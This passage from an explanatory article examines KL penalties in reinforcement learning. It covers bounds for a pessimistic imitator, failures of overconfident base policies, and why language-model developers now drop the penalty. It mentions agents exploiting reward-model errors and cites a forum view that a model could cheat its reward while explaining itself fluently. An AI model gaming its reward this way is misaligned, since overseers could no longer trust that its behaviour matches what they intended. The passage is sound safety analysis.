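Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of bad events while the imitator acts and the true policy stays in the set. An event that would have been unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator. In the example with two actions, however, the bound is informative for a single step only if the event had a probability below about 10⁻⁷³'⁰⁰⁰ under the demonstrator. The guarantee is useful for things the demonstrator would never do, but it provides very little assurance about things the demonstrator would do once in a million years.

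The method also has practical costs:

- The demonstrator's true policy has to be among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic.
- The designer has to estimate the prior probability of an unknown policy in order to choose α. They offer no general method for this.
- Somebody has to be available to answer. If the plausible policies disagree completely, no policy has a finite divergence from the imitator, so the agent must be able to decline to act.
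- Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model. The 2024 paper suggests that an ensemble of models might be a start, but doesn't recommend relying on one where a catastrophe is possible.

### Base policies that are too sure of themselves

A learned base policy can also have the opposite fault and be most confident in states unlike those it was trained on. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied simulated robots whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. The base policy was a neural network that predicted a mean and a variance for the expert's action in each state. In states unlike those in the demonstrations, the predicted variance collapsed almost to zero, when it should have been large because the network had little data on what the expert would do there.

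For normal distributions, the KL divergence includes the term (μ − μ₀)² / 2σ₀², where μ is the agent's mean action and μ₀ and σ₀² are the base policy's mean and variance. If the two means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The agent therefore has to copy the base policy even where that policy's actions are only guesses. The gradients that train the agent also grow in proportion to 1/σ₀², which makes learning unstable.

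Rudner and colleagues tested this by varying only the base policy's variance. They kept its mean actions fixed, and these were good enough for 60% of optimal performance. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and the agent's returns dropped. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

Their remedy is to use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. On a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, the agent reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, while the previous best method needed four times as many. In another test on this task, they gave every base policy the same mean actions and varied only how it estimated its uncertainty. The agent reached nearly 100% success with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with the neural network methods. Those methods included ensembles, which is discouraging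 for anyone hoping to approximate the pessimistic imitator with one. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 didn't solve the problem either.

The Gaussian process also takes more computing time. With 1,000 data points, a round of training on a simulated running task took 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000 points it took 47 seconds. On that task the agent did as well with one 1,000-step demonstration as with 15, so the extra time may not matter much.

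This remedy improves performance by reducing the agent's penalty for departing from the base policy in unfamiliar states. Such freedom is reasonable for a simulated hand, which can fail thousands of times without harm. But the 2024 paper warns about exactly this, since the agent would have more freedom in the first snow than on any dry day. An overconfident base policy isn't safe either, because it holds the agent to a guess that may be dangerous. Both faults come from using one number, the probability of an action, to represent what the demonstrator does and how well the imitator knows it. The pessimistic imitator separates the two by asking for help when it doesn't know what the demonstrator would do.

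### What language-model training does now

Whether developers use a KL penalty now depends largely on where the reward comes from. The published version of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) still describes all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularized, which is no longer a safe generalization.

When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, the penalty remains standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as typical of such training and gives the usual reason, that the agent may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. Some specialized systems keep it too. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalyst research, uses a penalty to prevent garbled language and "exploitative outputs".

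Many developers have dropped the penalty where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that recipes for reasoning models often left it out to speed up learning, and that it is now disappearing from the training of agents that use tools. He says that GLM-5's developers removed it and that the developers of the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In his own team's TMax recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has none. *DeepTool* (2026), another recipe for tool use, also sets the penalty to zero. These developers all publish their methods, and more secretive laboratories may do something different.

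Lambert gives two reasons for the change. First, a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. Second, when agents take dozens of steps and training uses slightly outdated data, the main source of instability is the gap between the policy that generated the data and the policy in training. Newer methods therefore limit that gap. One of them, DPPO, estimates how far the two policies have diverged on each token and ignores tokens where they differ too much. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which, without a KL penalty of this newer kind, the standard method's errors increased during training when rewards were rare.

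These limits keep each update small but don't keep the agent near any trusted policy. If each update can raise an action's probability by 10%, then 145 updates can turn a one-in-a-million action into a near certainty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the penalty is zero, the training objective no longer refers to the base model.

The agent's policy may stay fairly close to the base model even when the objective doesn't require it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) found that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original model, which helps the model retain its earlier skills. But if the easiest way to earn the reward is very different from anything the base model does, nothing in the objective stops the agent from learning it.

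Developers have therefore removed the penalty, mostly to speed up learning, rather than fixed the weakness that the 2024 result describes. Their experiments measure stability and reward, so they don't test whether a penalty keeps an agent close to the people it learned from. One reply in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could still cheat its reward and explain why in fluent paragraphs. The silent teacher experiment fits this view, but it is a single experiment with a model from 2023. A better test would use a stronger model and a fixed total budget, and count how often the behaviour the agent favours appears in the human data.
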